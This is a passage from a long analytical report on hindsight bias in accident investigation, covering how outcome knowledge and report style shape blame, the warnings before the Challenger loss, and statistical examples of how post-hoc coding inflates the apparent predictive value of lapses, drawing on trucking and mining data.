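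In a follow-up, 85 Vietnamese participants read the material in Vietnamese and 59 Americans read it in English. Among the Americans, the later version raised the average likelihood rating from 6.69 to 7.80 and the average foreseeability rating from 2.69 to 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 5. The Vietnamese readers showed no significant change. Von der Beck suggests that the text may have suited Western readers better, or that people in Vietnam, which is closer to Japan, had already settled on an explanation. Neither idea has been tested. The abstract of the published version, *Cultural Interpretations of Global Information?* (2017), reports that the later article increased hindsight bias but does not mention that the Vietnamese readers were an exception.

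The effect on readers is plausible but uneven. It appeared in judgments of inevitability in the Siberian study and in judgments of likelihood and foreseeability in the Fukushima studies, but one national group did not show it. Some of the effect may be reasonable, because participants in the Fukushima studies estimated how likely the accident had been, and someone who has just learned about a reactor's known risks has grounds for a higher estimate. But those readers saw facts that editors had chosen after the disaster, and they may not have known how many other facts the editors had left out.

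### How the style of a report changes the remedies

An official accident report can affect what people do as well as what they believe. In *Accident Report Interpretation*, Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) gave each of 93 construction company employees one of three reports on the same real near miss. Two fitters were tightening bolts high on an industrial tower when one knocked a heavy tool off a bolt. The tool fell 16 metres but hurt nobody.

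The error-focused report was the original from the incident, with identifying details removed. It tells a single story in which the men had not tied the tool to a lanyard or laid mats to catch it, although their own risk assessment called for both. Heraghty wrote the other two reports for the experiment. The systems report lists strengths and weaknesses in areas such as briefings and equipment. The multiple-accounts report gives each person's version in their own words, even where the versions conflict, and then lists the constraints the people faced.

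Each participant suggested three remedies, and two coders classified them without knowing which report they came from.

| | Error-focused report | Systems report | Multiple-accounts report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of remedies aimed at people | 28% | 8% | 5% |
| Remedies that punish somebody | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual statements about people | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Counterfactual statements about the system | 1 | 12 | 12 |

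Some answers were counterfactual statements, which describe what should have been different instead of proposing a remedy, such as "Workers should have used the tool lanyards". Readers of each of the three reports wrote a similar number of these. But 15 of the 16 from readers of the error-focused report were about people, compared with 4 of the 16 from readers of the multiple-accounts report. The report's style seems to have affected whom or what readers faulted more than how readily they found fault.

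The four punitive remedies, including one to dismiss the whole crew, are weaker evidence. Each participant made three suggestions, so two people could have made all four.

The reports differed in content as well as style. The two written for the experiment included background that the original left out, and Heraghty and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced readers. They argue that style and content are hard to separate in practice, because an author who wants a single clear story will drop whatever complicates it. They also cite an experiment by Thibodeau and Boroditsky in which wording seemed to matter by itself. People who read a description of a city's crime as a "beast" mostly proposed tougher enforcement, while those who read "virus" instead leaned more towards social reform.

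An omission like this could change how a lapse looks. According to the error-focused report, one of the fitters had not signed the risk assessment, which sounds like carelessness. A reader of the multiple-accounts report mentioned that both men had said the form would be used "against them" if something went wrong. That suggests a problem with how the company used its paperwork, which would probably affect many workers who never dropped anything.

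### Inheriting the author's selection

Someone who collects warning signs from inquiry reports or press histories finds only the ones their writers chose to include. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether skipped tests predict explosions, and looks up the two chemical plants. The inquiry report on the second plant describes the skipped valve test in detail. Published information about the first plant covers only its location, owner and products. The analyst will record a lapse at the plant that exploded and none at the other, although both technicians skipped the same test.

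Careful coding doesn't solve this problem, because the report's author knew the ending when choosing which events to include. Classifying every event by fixed criteria, and even hiding the ending from the coders, doesn't change that selection.

Reading more accounts of the same disaster may not help much in judging how foreseeable it was. Wikipedia's editors have to rely on published sources, and journalists looking back on a disaster often start from the official report. If five histories mention the same ignored memo, it may be because one investigator chose to include it.

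An inquiry report can still be good evidence that a lapse happened, but it is much weaker evidence of how unusual the lapse was or how noticeable it was at the time.

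## What do safety scientists object to in stories of missed warning signs, and are they right?

Safety scientists object that many stories of missed warning signs treat facts that stand out only because of the disaster as though they had stood out beforehand. They are often right, but some people did receive a clear warning, and the objection can become an excuse for them. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers and managers saw many signs that were unclear at the time and at least one clear warning.

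### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff cited, made the classic version of this objection in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American codebreakers were reading some of Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, yet the attack that December surprised almost everyone. Wohlstetter called evidence pointing to a particular danger a signal, and called the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it noise. Japanese officials had asked their consulate in Honolulu for reports on the ships in Pearl Harbor, which now looks like an obvious signal. But they had also asked for reports on ships in Panama and on the American west coast, where no raid followed. Other evidence pointed to an attack on South-East Asia or the Soviet Union.

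Japan was asking about ports it did not plan to attack as well as ports it did, so it was only slightly more likely to make this request about a port it planned to attack than about one it did not. American officials had plenty of signals, but they could not easily tell them from irrelevant information until after the attack.

Some investigators accept this point. The 1989 report on the Clapham Junction rail crash in London warned that almost any decision can look "more flawed and less sensible in the misleading light of hindsight". *Improving Learning through Interactive Case Studies*, which quotes this warning, adds that readers of accident reports may learn little because they are too busy wondering how anyone could have missed such obvious signs.

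### What reviewers take for granted

Woods and Cook write in *Perspectives on Human Error* that reviewers who know the outcome oversimplify the situation that people faced. These reviewers assume that someone who showed knowledge in one setting, such as an exam, would have recalled it in any other, and that people noticed and understood all the data that was physically available. They also assume that the goal that turned out to matter most was obvious beforehand.

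The Buncefield explosion illustrates the assumption about data. A storage tank overflowed after its gauge stuck, and a supervisor who had watched the level would have realised something was wrong. But Booth, the safety professor who wrote the SHP article on the case, points out that the night supervisor had many other jobs. Because of a mistake by the day shift, he also thought a slower pipeline was filling the tank, so he had no particular reason to watch that gauge.

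Two incidents in the Persian Gulf show how goals can conflict. In 1987 the captain of the American frigate Stark did not fire on an approaching Iraqi jet, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. In 1988 the captain of the Vincennes fired on what turned out to be an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. After either incident, it is easy to say which danger the captain should have put first. Woods and Cook mention that the US Navy treated the two captains differently, and that this sent a message to its other commanders.

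Woods and Cook also describe an early success for this way of thinking. In 1947, investigators blamed pilots for a number of military plane crashes because the aircraft could fly, other pilots flew them safely, and the instruments had displayed the necessary information. Fitts and Jones then studied pilots in the cockpit and found that the layout led them to misread instruments or operate the wrong control relatively often, especially when they were busy. Pilots usually caught these mistakes in time, and a mistake seldom caused an accident unless something else also went wrong. The mistakes were therefore a good reason to redesign the cockpit, even though they were poor predictors of a crash.

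Local rationality, the principle behind much of this work, is easy to misread as a defence of what people did. Woods and Cook say that behaviour can be rational from a person's own point of view and still be mistaken or break a rule. Dekker goes further, arguing that people's actions must have made sense to them, because otherwise they would not have done them. No evidence could count against this version of the principle, and it applies equally to a technician who skips a valve test to get home early and one who skips it believing it is pointless. The principle is useful advice on how to investigate, but an investigator can't use it to judge whether a particular decision was reasonable.

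### How investigators turn a tangle into a line

Dekker's *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002) describes three ways investigators make a confused series of events look like a straight path to disaster. One is to pick fragments out of context and group them under a theme.

In December 1995 an American Airlines jet from Miami flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The official report drew attention to the crew's haste. The flight had left almost two hours late, and the captain had asked the first officer to keep their speed up during the descent, apparently so that the delay would not cut into the flight attendants' required rest. About ten minutes later, a controller offered a more direct landing on a different runway. The pilots took four seconds to discuss the offer and accept it, and the first officer said they would have to "scramble to get down".

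Dekker objects that the remarks cited as evidence of hurry were spread over more than half an hour of flying, that each had its own background, and that much happened between them. In his view, the investigators supplied the theme of hurry themselves and then used it to guide their search for evidence.

This seems too strong. Both remarks are plainly about speed, so the investigators did not invent the haste. But they could not show from one recording that haste distinguished this flight from others. They would have needed recordings from other late flights, whose crews may often say the same things before landing safely.

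Investigators can also list what people could have done to avoid the accident, and aviation's official definition of a contributing factor encourages this. In 1994 a USAir jet crashed in Charlotte, North Carolina, after flying into a sudden change in the wind. The accident report stated that the aircraft could have got through if the crew had held the nose at 15 degrees, set a particular thrust and raised the landing gear on schedule. Dekker accepts that such statements can help people find countermeasures, but they do not explain why the crew acted as they did. A series of them also makes the flight look like a string of wrong choices, when the pilots may not have noticed that they were making a choice.

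In the last mechanism, investigators measure people against rules and data collected after the accident. The Cali report noted that one pilot had made a computer entry without checking it or getting the other pilot's approval, contrary to procedures. Boeing, the manufacturer, listed the instruments that would have shown the crew they were turning the wrong way. But a map display would have shown the turn "if selected", and the crew "may have" tuned in a radio beacon that would have helped, so some of the data they seemed to ignore may never have been on their screens.

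Dekker adds that an investigator who searches the rulebook can nearly always find a mismatch between the rules and what people did, and that such mismatches also occur when there is no accident. The cockpit audits strongly support this, since crews deliberately departed from procedure on about half of ordinary flights.

Critics of stories about missed warning signs can tell such stories themselves. After a military helicopter crashed in Scotland in 1994, killing 29 people, an inquiry found the dead pilots grossly negligent. Dekker, drawing on a newspaper report, complains that nobody seriously investigated possible faults in the aircraft, such as 160 reported cases since 1994 of controls moving without a command. Those cases are a good reason to examine the helicopter, but most of them probably came after the crash, and they stand out because of it. On their own, they are no better evidence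 of the cause than a list of the pilots' mistakes would be.

### The Rogers Commission on Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Morton Thiokol made the boosters as steel segments, which workers joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary as backup, sealed each of these "field joints". NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work.

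The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, called its chapter on the joint "An Accident Rooted in History". It concluded that managers at NASA and Thiokol had failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. The table lists some of the warnings the commission found and what followed each one.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
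|---|---|---|
| October 1977 | Marshall engineer Leon Ray calls leaving the joint unchanged "unacceptable" and recommends a redesign | NASA later judges larger O-rings and thicker shims to be enough |
| January 1978 and January 1979 | Ray drafts two memos for his branch chief to send, the first warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure" | The Commission finds no reply |
| November 1981 | Hot gas erodes a primary O-ring in flight for the first time | Marshall does not enter it in its problem-tracking system |
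| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, with the O-rings at 53°F, gas passes the primary ring in two field joints and heat reaches a secondary ring | Thiokol calls the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | Inspectors find that a primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed on an April flight, and that gas eroded its backup | Marshall imposes a "launch constraint", then waives it for every flight |
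| July 1985 | Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warns that the same failure in a field joint could cause "loss of human life" | Thiokol sets up a task force three weeks later |
| October 1985 | Thiokol manager R. V. Ebeling begins a report on delays to the task force with "HELP!" | Flights continue |

Under Marshall's rules, a launch constraint meant that engineers had to resolve a problem, or explain why it would not occur on the next flight, before the shuttle could fly. The booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, had imposed this one and could also waive it. Five days before Challenger's launch, after a request from Thiokol, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed. The Thiokol engineer Brian Russell was still trying to fix it, and when the Commission asked why he had proposed closing it, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that the closure was an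 error.

The table is very damaging when read from top to bottom. But safety scientists object to this kind of short list because people selected its entries from many years of work after they knew which part had failed.

### How the same signs looked at the time

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed how the engineers interpreted each sign when it arrived. In a later chapter, *System Effects*, she describes the signals as mixed, weak or routine.

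The warning signs were mixed because a flight with damage was often followed by one with less damage or none, which persuaded engineers that they had understood and fixed the problem. The Commission's own evidence fits this, since the deepest erosion found on a primary ring in a field joint came from the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Anyone watching that measure would not have seen it get steadily worse.

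Weak signals came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. After the cold launch of January 1985, Thiokol attributed the damage partly to what it called the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Engineers who believed this had little reason to expect similar weather within a year.

Other signals became routine. O-rings in the nozzle joints, elsewhere on the boosters, were damaged on 12 percent of flights at first. The rate rose to 56 percent and then 88 percent as Thiokol raised the air pressure in its pre-launch leak test. The test could blow holes in the protective putty, and hot gas could reach the rings through those holes. The Rogers Commission found that both Thiokol and NASA knew this and accepted it because the stronger test gave more assurance that the rings would seal. The engineers saw much of the damage as a side effect of a safety check.

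Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance: people gradually come to treat an anomaly as normal as long as nothing terrible follows. Many shuttle parts did not work as expected on every mission. The managers took danger seriously and halted flights for problems that looked clearly threatening, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. The experiments on near misses suggest why each safe return would have reassured them.

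Vaughan and the Commission disagree about whether anyone broke the rules. Psych Safety, a guide to research on workplace safety, says Vaughan's book found that nobody did, and Vaughan told Times Higher Education that the violations were only "alleged". But the Commission found that NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to a higher level of management, and the managers at that level apparently did not know about this one. Unless the Commission misunderstood the requirement, Psych Safety's summary overstates how well NASA followed its rules.

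They also differ on who knew. Vaughan says that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem and its history, and that the real question was how people defined the risk. The Commission quoted senior officials who said they had not known how serious the problem was. Both accounts are partly right. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters in detail on all the earlier erosion and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. But several senior managers had not heard about Thiokol's concern over cold.

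The Commission also wrote that the people who approved the launch would very probably have decided against it if they "had known all of the facts". Dekker criticises counterfactuals of this kind. Managers at Marshall knew many of the facts and still supported the launch.

NASA transferred or retired the managers it considered responsible and changed many of its procedures. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia. Over the preceding years, engineers had come to accept that foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the spacecraft. Vaughan, who worked on the Columbia investigation, argues that the Rogers Commission had concentrated on individual managers and largely failed to address the budget pressures and culture behind their decisions. This is the best practical argument for the critique, because the danger can remain if investigators misidentify the cause of an accident.

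Vaughan's comparison of the two lost shuttles doesn't show that normalized anomalies are good predictors of disaster, because it leaves out organisations that tolerated similar anomalies and never had an accident. If shuttles did have anomalies on every mission, most of the anomalies engineers learned to live with did no great harm.

### The night before the launch

Vaughan's reconstruction explains the years before 1986 much better than it excuses the final decision to launch. On 27 January, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's booster project director, heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F overnight. He recalls in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* immediately worrying about the O-rings. Thiokol and NASA arranged an emergency teleconference for that evening.

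Thiokol first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. Its managers then reversed this advice, but the Rogers Commission found that its engineers continued to oppose the launch. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports that the engineers had warned the cold could freeze the rubber and trigger a disaster.

This warning was more specific than most of those in the table. Boisjoly's memo in July had asked for a team to solve the problem, and Ebeling's in October had complained about paperwork and delays. On the night of the teleconference, without knowing the outcome, the engineers named the part, the mechanism and the condition that would set it off, and they objected to the launch planned for the next morning.

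They also had a physical reason. In 1985 Thiokol had compressed O-rings between metal plates, then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening at ignition. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade the managers. They had useful data from earlier flights, but nobody set it out in a way that showed the link between cold and O-ring damage. The managers compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place at 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious trend. When the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, it found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20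 flights at 66°F or above.

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The true odds are less extreme, because the Commission could choose the 65°F dividing line after seeing the results. The pattern was still worth worrying about, but the Commission went too far in calling damage below 65°F "almost a certainty". If the real rate were 50 percent, all four cold flights would still have damage one time in 16.

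The managers mistakenly left out the cases in which nothing went wrong, which made cold look like a worse predictor than it was. At the two chemical plants, the same omission makes a skipped test look like a better predictor than it is. Selecting cases by their outcome can therefore hide a real warning as well as create a false one.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used records from 23 earlier flights to estimate that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F, the temperature at launch, was at least 13 percent. Waiting until 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 percent.

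The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because it extends a trend 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data. The statisticians also knew how the launch had ended when they decided to study temperature. That would be a serious weakness in most accident research, because a researcher who can choose from dozens of variables will often find one that seems to explain the outcome. It matters less here because the engineers had singled out temperature the night before the launch.

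If the risk was 13 percent, Challenger was likely to return safely. If it had, many people would have remembered the engineers as alarmists, even though their objection would have been just as sound.

### When "hindsight" becomes an excuse

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) opens with a parable showing that leading critics of hindsight saw how their argument could extend beyond operators. A machine operator enters the wrong number and the machine blows up. Some "enlightened people" say it is wrong to blame him, because managers and designers created the conditions for the mistake. The managers and designers answer that they hadn't known the consequences either. A small voice reminds the enlightened people that they have the benefit of hindsight, and they don't know what to reply. If limited knowledge excuses the operator, it is hard to explain why it should not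 excuse everyone else.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who has studied many industrial disasters, attacks the objection more directly. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), he accepts that hindsight distorts blame, especially in negligence trials. But he considers hindsight "a virtue, not a vice" when the aim is prevention, because it reveals things that the people involved could not see.

Hopkins's argument depends on distinguishing two meanings of "cause". A sufficient cause makes the outcome inevitable, so knowing about it would let someone predict the accident. A necessary cause, or "but-for" cause, is one without which the accident would not have happened. Hopkins says that investigators look for necessary causes, so they don't need to predict anything. If the O-rings had sealed, Challenger would have survived, and NASA could learn from that whether or not anyone could have foreseen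 the leak.

This refutes the claim that looking back is pointless. But Hopkins acknowledges that every accident has an infinite number of but-for causes, including the victim's decision to come to work that day, and recommends concentrating on the ones that somebody can control. There may still be dozens of those. To decide which to spend money on, an organisation needs to know roughly how often each one leads to harm, and it can't learn that from accidents alone.

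The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Dekker grants that counterfactuals can help with prevention, Hopkins grants that hindsight distorts blame, and Booth holds both views. They disagree more about how many warnings were clear at the time. Hopkins argues that tell-tale signs always precede a disaster, according to the publisher's description of his book on the Moura coal mine in Australia, where 11 men died in 1994. *A culture of denial*, also by Hopkins, compares Moura with a flood at the Gretley mine and finds that managers at both discounted the possibility of disaster and dismissed the signs of it. But even if signs always come before disasters, they may be just as common at mines that never have one.

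Some researchers think investigators miss real warnings because they don't look hard enough. In a conference talk on mine disasters, Quinlan (2016) lists several mines where workers, supervisors or consultants had serious concerns beforehand, and observes that investigators seldom explore these concerns. One exception was the inquiry into the Upper Big Branch disaster in West Virginia, which interviewed many miners and even family members. Such interviews are valuable, but memory can distort what people report, so a complaint dated before the disaster is much better evidence.

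Dien, Dechy and Guillaume (2012), in *Accident investigation*, argue that common methods start almost at the moment of failure and so miss slow declines in safety. They praise the Columbia investigators for going back 22 years to the first shuttle launch. Investigators who go back further can find a trend that isn't visible in any single memo, but they also have many more events to choose from and can pick the ones that fit their story.

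The Buncefield case shows that the plea of hindsight can be fair for one warning sign and weak for another at the same site. A backup switch should have stopped the petrol when the tank was full. It needed a padlock as a balancing weight, but the supplier's engineers thought the padlocks were an optional security feature and left them in the control room. Booth says nobody knew the switch could not work, so the missing padlock meant nothing to anyone until after the explosion. The gauge, however, was notoriously unreliable, and supervisors kept calling out the supplier to repair it. Booth argues that nobody had told managers how bad the problem was, but managers could not claim there had been no sign of it. Booth was an expert witness for Total, one of the companies on trial, and he warns readers that this may have biased him. A reader commenting on his article adds that accusations of hindsight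 bias can themselves be biased.

A more recent inquiry found a warning sign that was clear without hindsight. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Grosvenor Fire Case Study* (2023) quotes Hopkins on the 2020 explosion at Anglo American's Grosvenor coal mine in Australia. Senior managers believed that they never sacrificed safety to production, but the Board of Inquiry found that the mine had consistently produced coal faster than its drainage system could handle the methane this released. Methane is explosive, and managers could have compared the amount of gas with the drainage capacity in any ordinary week. Their sincere belief may explain why they carried on, but it doesn't make the shortfall ambiguous. However, the Board already knew about the explosion when it called the resulting risk "unacceptable".

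### Telling a real warning from a manufactured one

These cases suggest four tests for a warning that someone discovers after a disaster. First, it should have been recorded before the event, because people's memories of their own doubts are unreliable. A record alone proves little, since any large organisation has many memos raising concerns, and a search after a disaster will usually find one.

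The warning should also be specific to the failure. Ideally it identifies the part, how it could fail and under what conditions. A memo complaining that a safety team lacks support is too general, because it could precede almost any accident.

The hardest test to apply is whether the warning was distinguishable from the usual alarms, because it requires looking for similar warnings that came to nothing. If engineers object to every launch, their objections don't help predict which one will fail. Many inquiries never count the other objections, so their readers can't tell whether the warning stood out.

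Finally, the warning should have been strong enough to justify action at the time, given what the action would have cost. Few warnings are certain, and *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, argues that military planners who wait for certainty risk catastrophe. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, treats the problem as a choice between raising an alert now and waiting to learn more. For Challenger, the statisticians' figures imply that waiting for warmer weather would have lowered the risk by about 11 percentage points, so a delay was worthwhile unless it cost more than about a ninth of the value of the shuttle and its crew.

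The table applies the four tests to six of the signs described so far.

| Sign | On record beforehand? | Specific to the failure? | Distinct from usual alarms? | What it justified then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memos on the shuttle joint, 1978–79 | Yes | The joint, but not the cold | Unclear | Redesign or more tests |
| O-ring damage on the 53°F flight | Yes | Yes | Partly, since damage was common but heat had not reached a backup ring before | Cold tests, and perhaps a temperature limit |
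| Engineers' objection the night before | Yes | Yes | Probably | A delay |
| Missing padlock at Buncefield | No | Only to someone who knew its purpose | No | Nothing |
| Sticking gauge at Buncefield | Yes | Yes | No, the fault was routine | A lasting repair |
| Skipped test at the second plant | Only as a false signature | Yes | No, the first plant had one too | Doing the test |

A warning can pass all four tests without reaching the person who needed it. Engineers objected to the Challenger launch, but the officials who gave final approval had not heard that the engineers still objected after Thiokol's managers changed their advice. The people who had heard this and supported the launch anyway deserve more blame.

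A sign can also be worth acting on even if it is a weak predictor. The sticking gauge and the skipped valve test were too ordinary to show that an explosion was coming. Repairing the gauge and doing the test were still sensible, because they took little effort compared with the harm they might prevent.

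## How far can outcome knowledge inflate the predictive value of an early lapse?

Outcome knowledge can make a weak predictor look strong even if every fact in the record is true. In the invented example below, it raises the apparent predictive value of a serious lapse from about 10 percent to 32 percent. Studies that recorded lapses first and counted accidents afterwards have mostly found modest links between the two.

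### Two hundred firms

In a hypothetical hazardous industry, 10 of 200 firms later have a disaster, so the base rate is 5 percent. Coders read every firm's early records without knowing which firms had a disaster, and use fixed criteria to identify serious lapses. They find a serious lapse at 2 of the 10 disaster firms and at 19 of the other 190.

A serious lapse occurs at 20 percent of the disaster firms and 10 percent of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Of the 21 firms with a serious lapse, 2 have a disaster and 19 never do, so the predictive value is about 9.5 percent. The lapse is still informative, since it nearly doubles the estimated risk.

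Now suppose the coders know how each firm ended up. One disaster firm had finished a safety review three weeks late, which the blind coders classed as minor. The coders who know about the disaster see the delay as a warning sign and upgrade it to serious. They do the same at six more disaster firms and leave the ratings of the other 190 firms unchanged. The firms' conduct is the same as before, but nine of the 10 disaster firms are now coded as having a serious lapse.

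| Coding | Disaster firms with a serious lapse | Other firms with one | Likelihood ratio | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 2 of 10 | 19 of 190 | 2 | 9.5% |
| One upgrade | 3 of 10 | 19 of 190 | 3 | 13.6% |
| Three upgrades | 5 of 10 | 19 of 190 | 5 | 20.8% |
| Seven upgrades | 9 of 10 | 19 of 190 | 9 | 32.1% |

Multiplying the odds of disaster by the likelihood ratio gives the odds for firms with a lapse, and those odds give the predictive value. Before anyone looks for lapses, the odds are 10 to 190, or 1 to 19. A likelihood ratio of 2 makes them 2 to 19, so the predictive value is 2 firms in 21. A ratio of 9 makes them 9 to 19, so the predictive value is 9 firms in 28.

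The coders changed only 3.5 percent of the files, but there are only ten disaster firms, so upgrading a lapse at one of them adds 1 to the likelihood ratio. Wrongly upgrading a lapse at one of the other 190 firms would have a much smaller effect, lowering the ratio from 2 to 1.9.

A significance test would not reveal the problem. If 10 percent of firms in each group had serious lapses, at least two of the 10 disaster firms would have one by chance about one time in four, and nine would less than one time in a million. Someone who relied on the test would therefore doubt the accurate count of two and accept the inflated count of nine.

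Even if coders upgraded a lapse at every disaster firm to "serious", the likelihood ratio could not exceed 10, because 10 percent of the other firms have a serious lapse too. Upgrading can therefore inflate the ratio most with labels that coders rarely give to ordinary firms, such as "serious" or "flagrant". These labels also leave a lot to the coder's judgment.

### How many labels would coders change?

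The seven upgrades are invented, and a smaller number may be more realistic. The closest evidence comes from the anaesthetists, whose "appropriate" ratings fell by about 30 percentage points when a patient's injury was permanent. A shift of that size would mean three upgrades among the 10 disaster firms and raise the predictive value to about 21 percent. This is a rough guide, because the anaesthetists were rating care rather than classifying lapses, and the patient was harmed in both versions.

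Coders looking for an event to reclassify as a lapse will usually find one. Newswise quotes Peter Madsen, who studied near misses at 64 American airlines, as saying that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights.

Applying the looser standard to all 200 firms would reveal the inflation. The coders upgraded minor lapses at seven of the eight disaster firms that had no serious one. If minor lapses were just as common elsewhere, about 150 of the 171 other firms without a serious lapse would have one too. With those upgraded as well, 9 of 10 disaster firms and about 169 of 190 others would count as having a serious lapse, a likelihood ratio of about 1. The looser standard would then have no predictive value, and it appeared to have some only because the coders applied it only to the disaster firms.

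### The estimate for a single firm

Relabelling distorts the statistics for the whole group, but hindsight bias can also distort a reader's estimate for one firm, even when every label is right. For each of the two disaster firms where the blind coders found a serious lapse, the risk was about 9.5 percent on the evidence available beforehand. If knowing about the disaster multiplies a reader's odds by 1.96, the average in Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, the reader will put the risk at about 17 percent.

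That figure is only a rough guide, because the factor varied from 1.2 to 3.5, which would give 11 to 27 percent here. A real inquiry report is longer than Fischhoff's passages and explains the outcome, which might strengthen the bias. But a reader who has seen the blind count of 2 in 21 may simply use that.

Applying the same factor to the relabelled 32 percent would give 48 percent. But this probably counts some of the bias twice, because a reader's search for an explanation could make both the lapse look serious and the disaster look likely.

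### When nothing bad happens

Coders can also make the opposite error and downgrade lapses that ended harmlessly. Suppose they know that the other 190 firms never had a disaster and dismiss 10 of the 19 serious lapses there as technicalities. They then record a serious lapse at 2 of the 10 disaster firms and 9 of the 190 others. The likelihood ratio rises to 4.2 and the predictive value to 18 percent. If the coders also make the seven upgrades, the ratio rises to 19 and the predictive value to 50 percent.

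Downgrading therefore makes serious lapses look more predictive of disaster, but it also makes the 10 downgraded firms look safer. About 4 percent of firms without a serious lapse under the new coding have a disaster, so a reader would put the risk for each of the 10 at about 4 percent instead of 9.5 percent. People make a similar mistake when they feel safer after a near miss.

Looking only at disaster firms is a separate mistake that would mislead even an unbiased reader. That reader would correctly find serious lapses at 2 of the 10 firms, but could not calculate a likelihood ratio without knowing how common such lapses were at other firms. The ratio would be 10 if 2 percent of the other firms had serious lapses, but 0.5 if 40 percent did, in which case a lapse would suggest a lower risk of disaster. Adding the other firms would solve this problem but would not correct biased labels.

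### Truck and bus companies followed forward

Researchers can avoid relabelling by using records from before the outcome and then tracking what happens. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, did this on a large scale in *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014). It rebuilt the scoring system that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the regulator of trucks and buses, uses to choose companies for attention. GAO scored companies on their violations and crashes from December 2007 to December 2009, then counted their crashes over the next 18 months.

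The system labels a company "high risk" if it scores badly enough in several categories, such as unsafe driving and vehicle maintenance. One category is past crashes, so the label doesn't depend on lapses alone. The auditors also tried a stricter version that scored only companies with at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category. The likelihood ratios in the table are calculated from the auditors' counts.

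| | Regulator's method | Stricter data requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 89,212 | 44,008 |
| Base rate (share that later crashed) | 32.2% | 48.2% |
| High risk, among companies that crashed | 9.8% | 19.0% |
| High risk, among companies that did not | 7.3% | 8.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.35 | 2.2 |
| Predictive value | 39.0% | 67.1% |

The predictive value of 67 percent is high partly because almost half of the companies in that column crashed. At the 5 percent base rate in the 200-firm example, the same likelihood ratio of 2.2 would give a predictive value of only about 10 percent.

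The results also depend heavily on the comparison group. Under the regulator's method, 27 percent of the companies that crashed had a bad score for unsafe driving, compared with 47 percent of those that did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.57, so a bad score appeared to predict fewer crashes. Company size probably explains this. Nearly all the one-vehicle companies with a score for unsafe driving had a bad one, and a company with one vehicle has few chances to crash. Among companies with at least 20 vehicles, the ratio was 2.6.

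Some lapses were much more informative than others. For 593 of the roughly 750 regulations GAO examined, fewer than 1 percent of companies had a violation, which was too few to test. Only two violations, speeding and driving without a seat belt, predicted crashes consistently in every test. Most of the others may still be dangerous, but an analyst could not show it from two years of records.

The regulator's own evaluation sounds more favourable. FMCSA's *The Carrier Safety Measurement System (CSMS) Effectiveness Test* (2014) reports that companies the system selected for attention later had 4.82 crashes per 100 vehicles, 79 percent more than the 2.69 at other companies. The rate rose with the number of categories in which a company did badly, reaching 7.17 for five or more. But companies with bad scores for driver fitness, which covers matters such as licences, crashed slightly less than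 average. After revising the system, the regulator reported in *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) that the selected companies had 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, against a national rate of 5.00.

These results are compatible with the auditors' because the regulator compared crash rates for whole groups, while the auditors also checked whether each company had a crash. Under the regulator's method, 61 percent of the high-risk companies had no crash in the 18 months, so a minority accounted for all of the group's crashes. The group rate is useful for deciding where to send inspectors, but it is less informative about any one company.

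The study's likelihood ratios could be too low or too high. Some high-risk companies may have improved because the regulator contacted them, which would make their earlier violations look less predictive. Trucks that cover more miles have more chances both to break a rule and to crash, which could make violations look more predictive, and more than half of the companies had not reported their mileage. Most of the crashes killed nobody, so the ratios may not apply to rare disasters.

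### Mines and airlines

In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), Yorio and Moore tested a 1930s idea that many minor incidents precede each serious one, looking specifically at deaths. Using data on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012, they compared each mine's incidents in one year with whether anyone died there in the next. Mines must report certain events even if nobody is hurt, such as an unplanned roof fall or a fire that burns for more than 30 minutes.

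| What happened at the mine in one year | Odds of a death the next year | After allowing for mine size |
|---|---|---|
| One more reported incident without injury | 1.08 times | 1.02 times |
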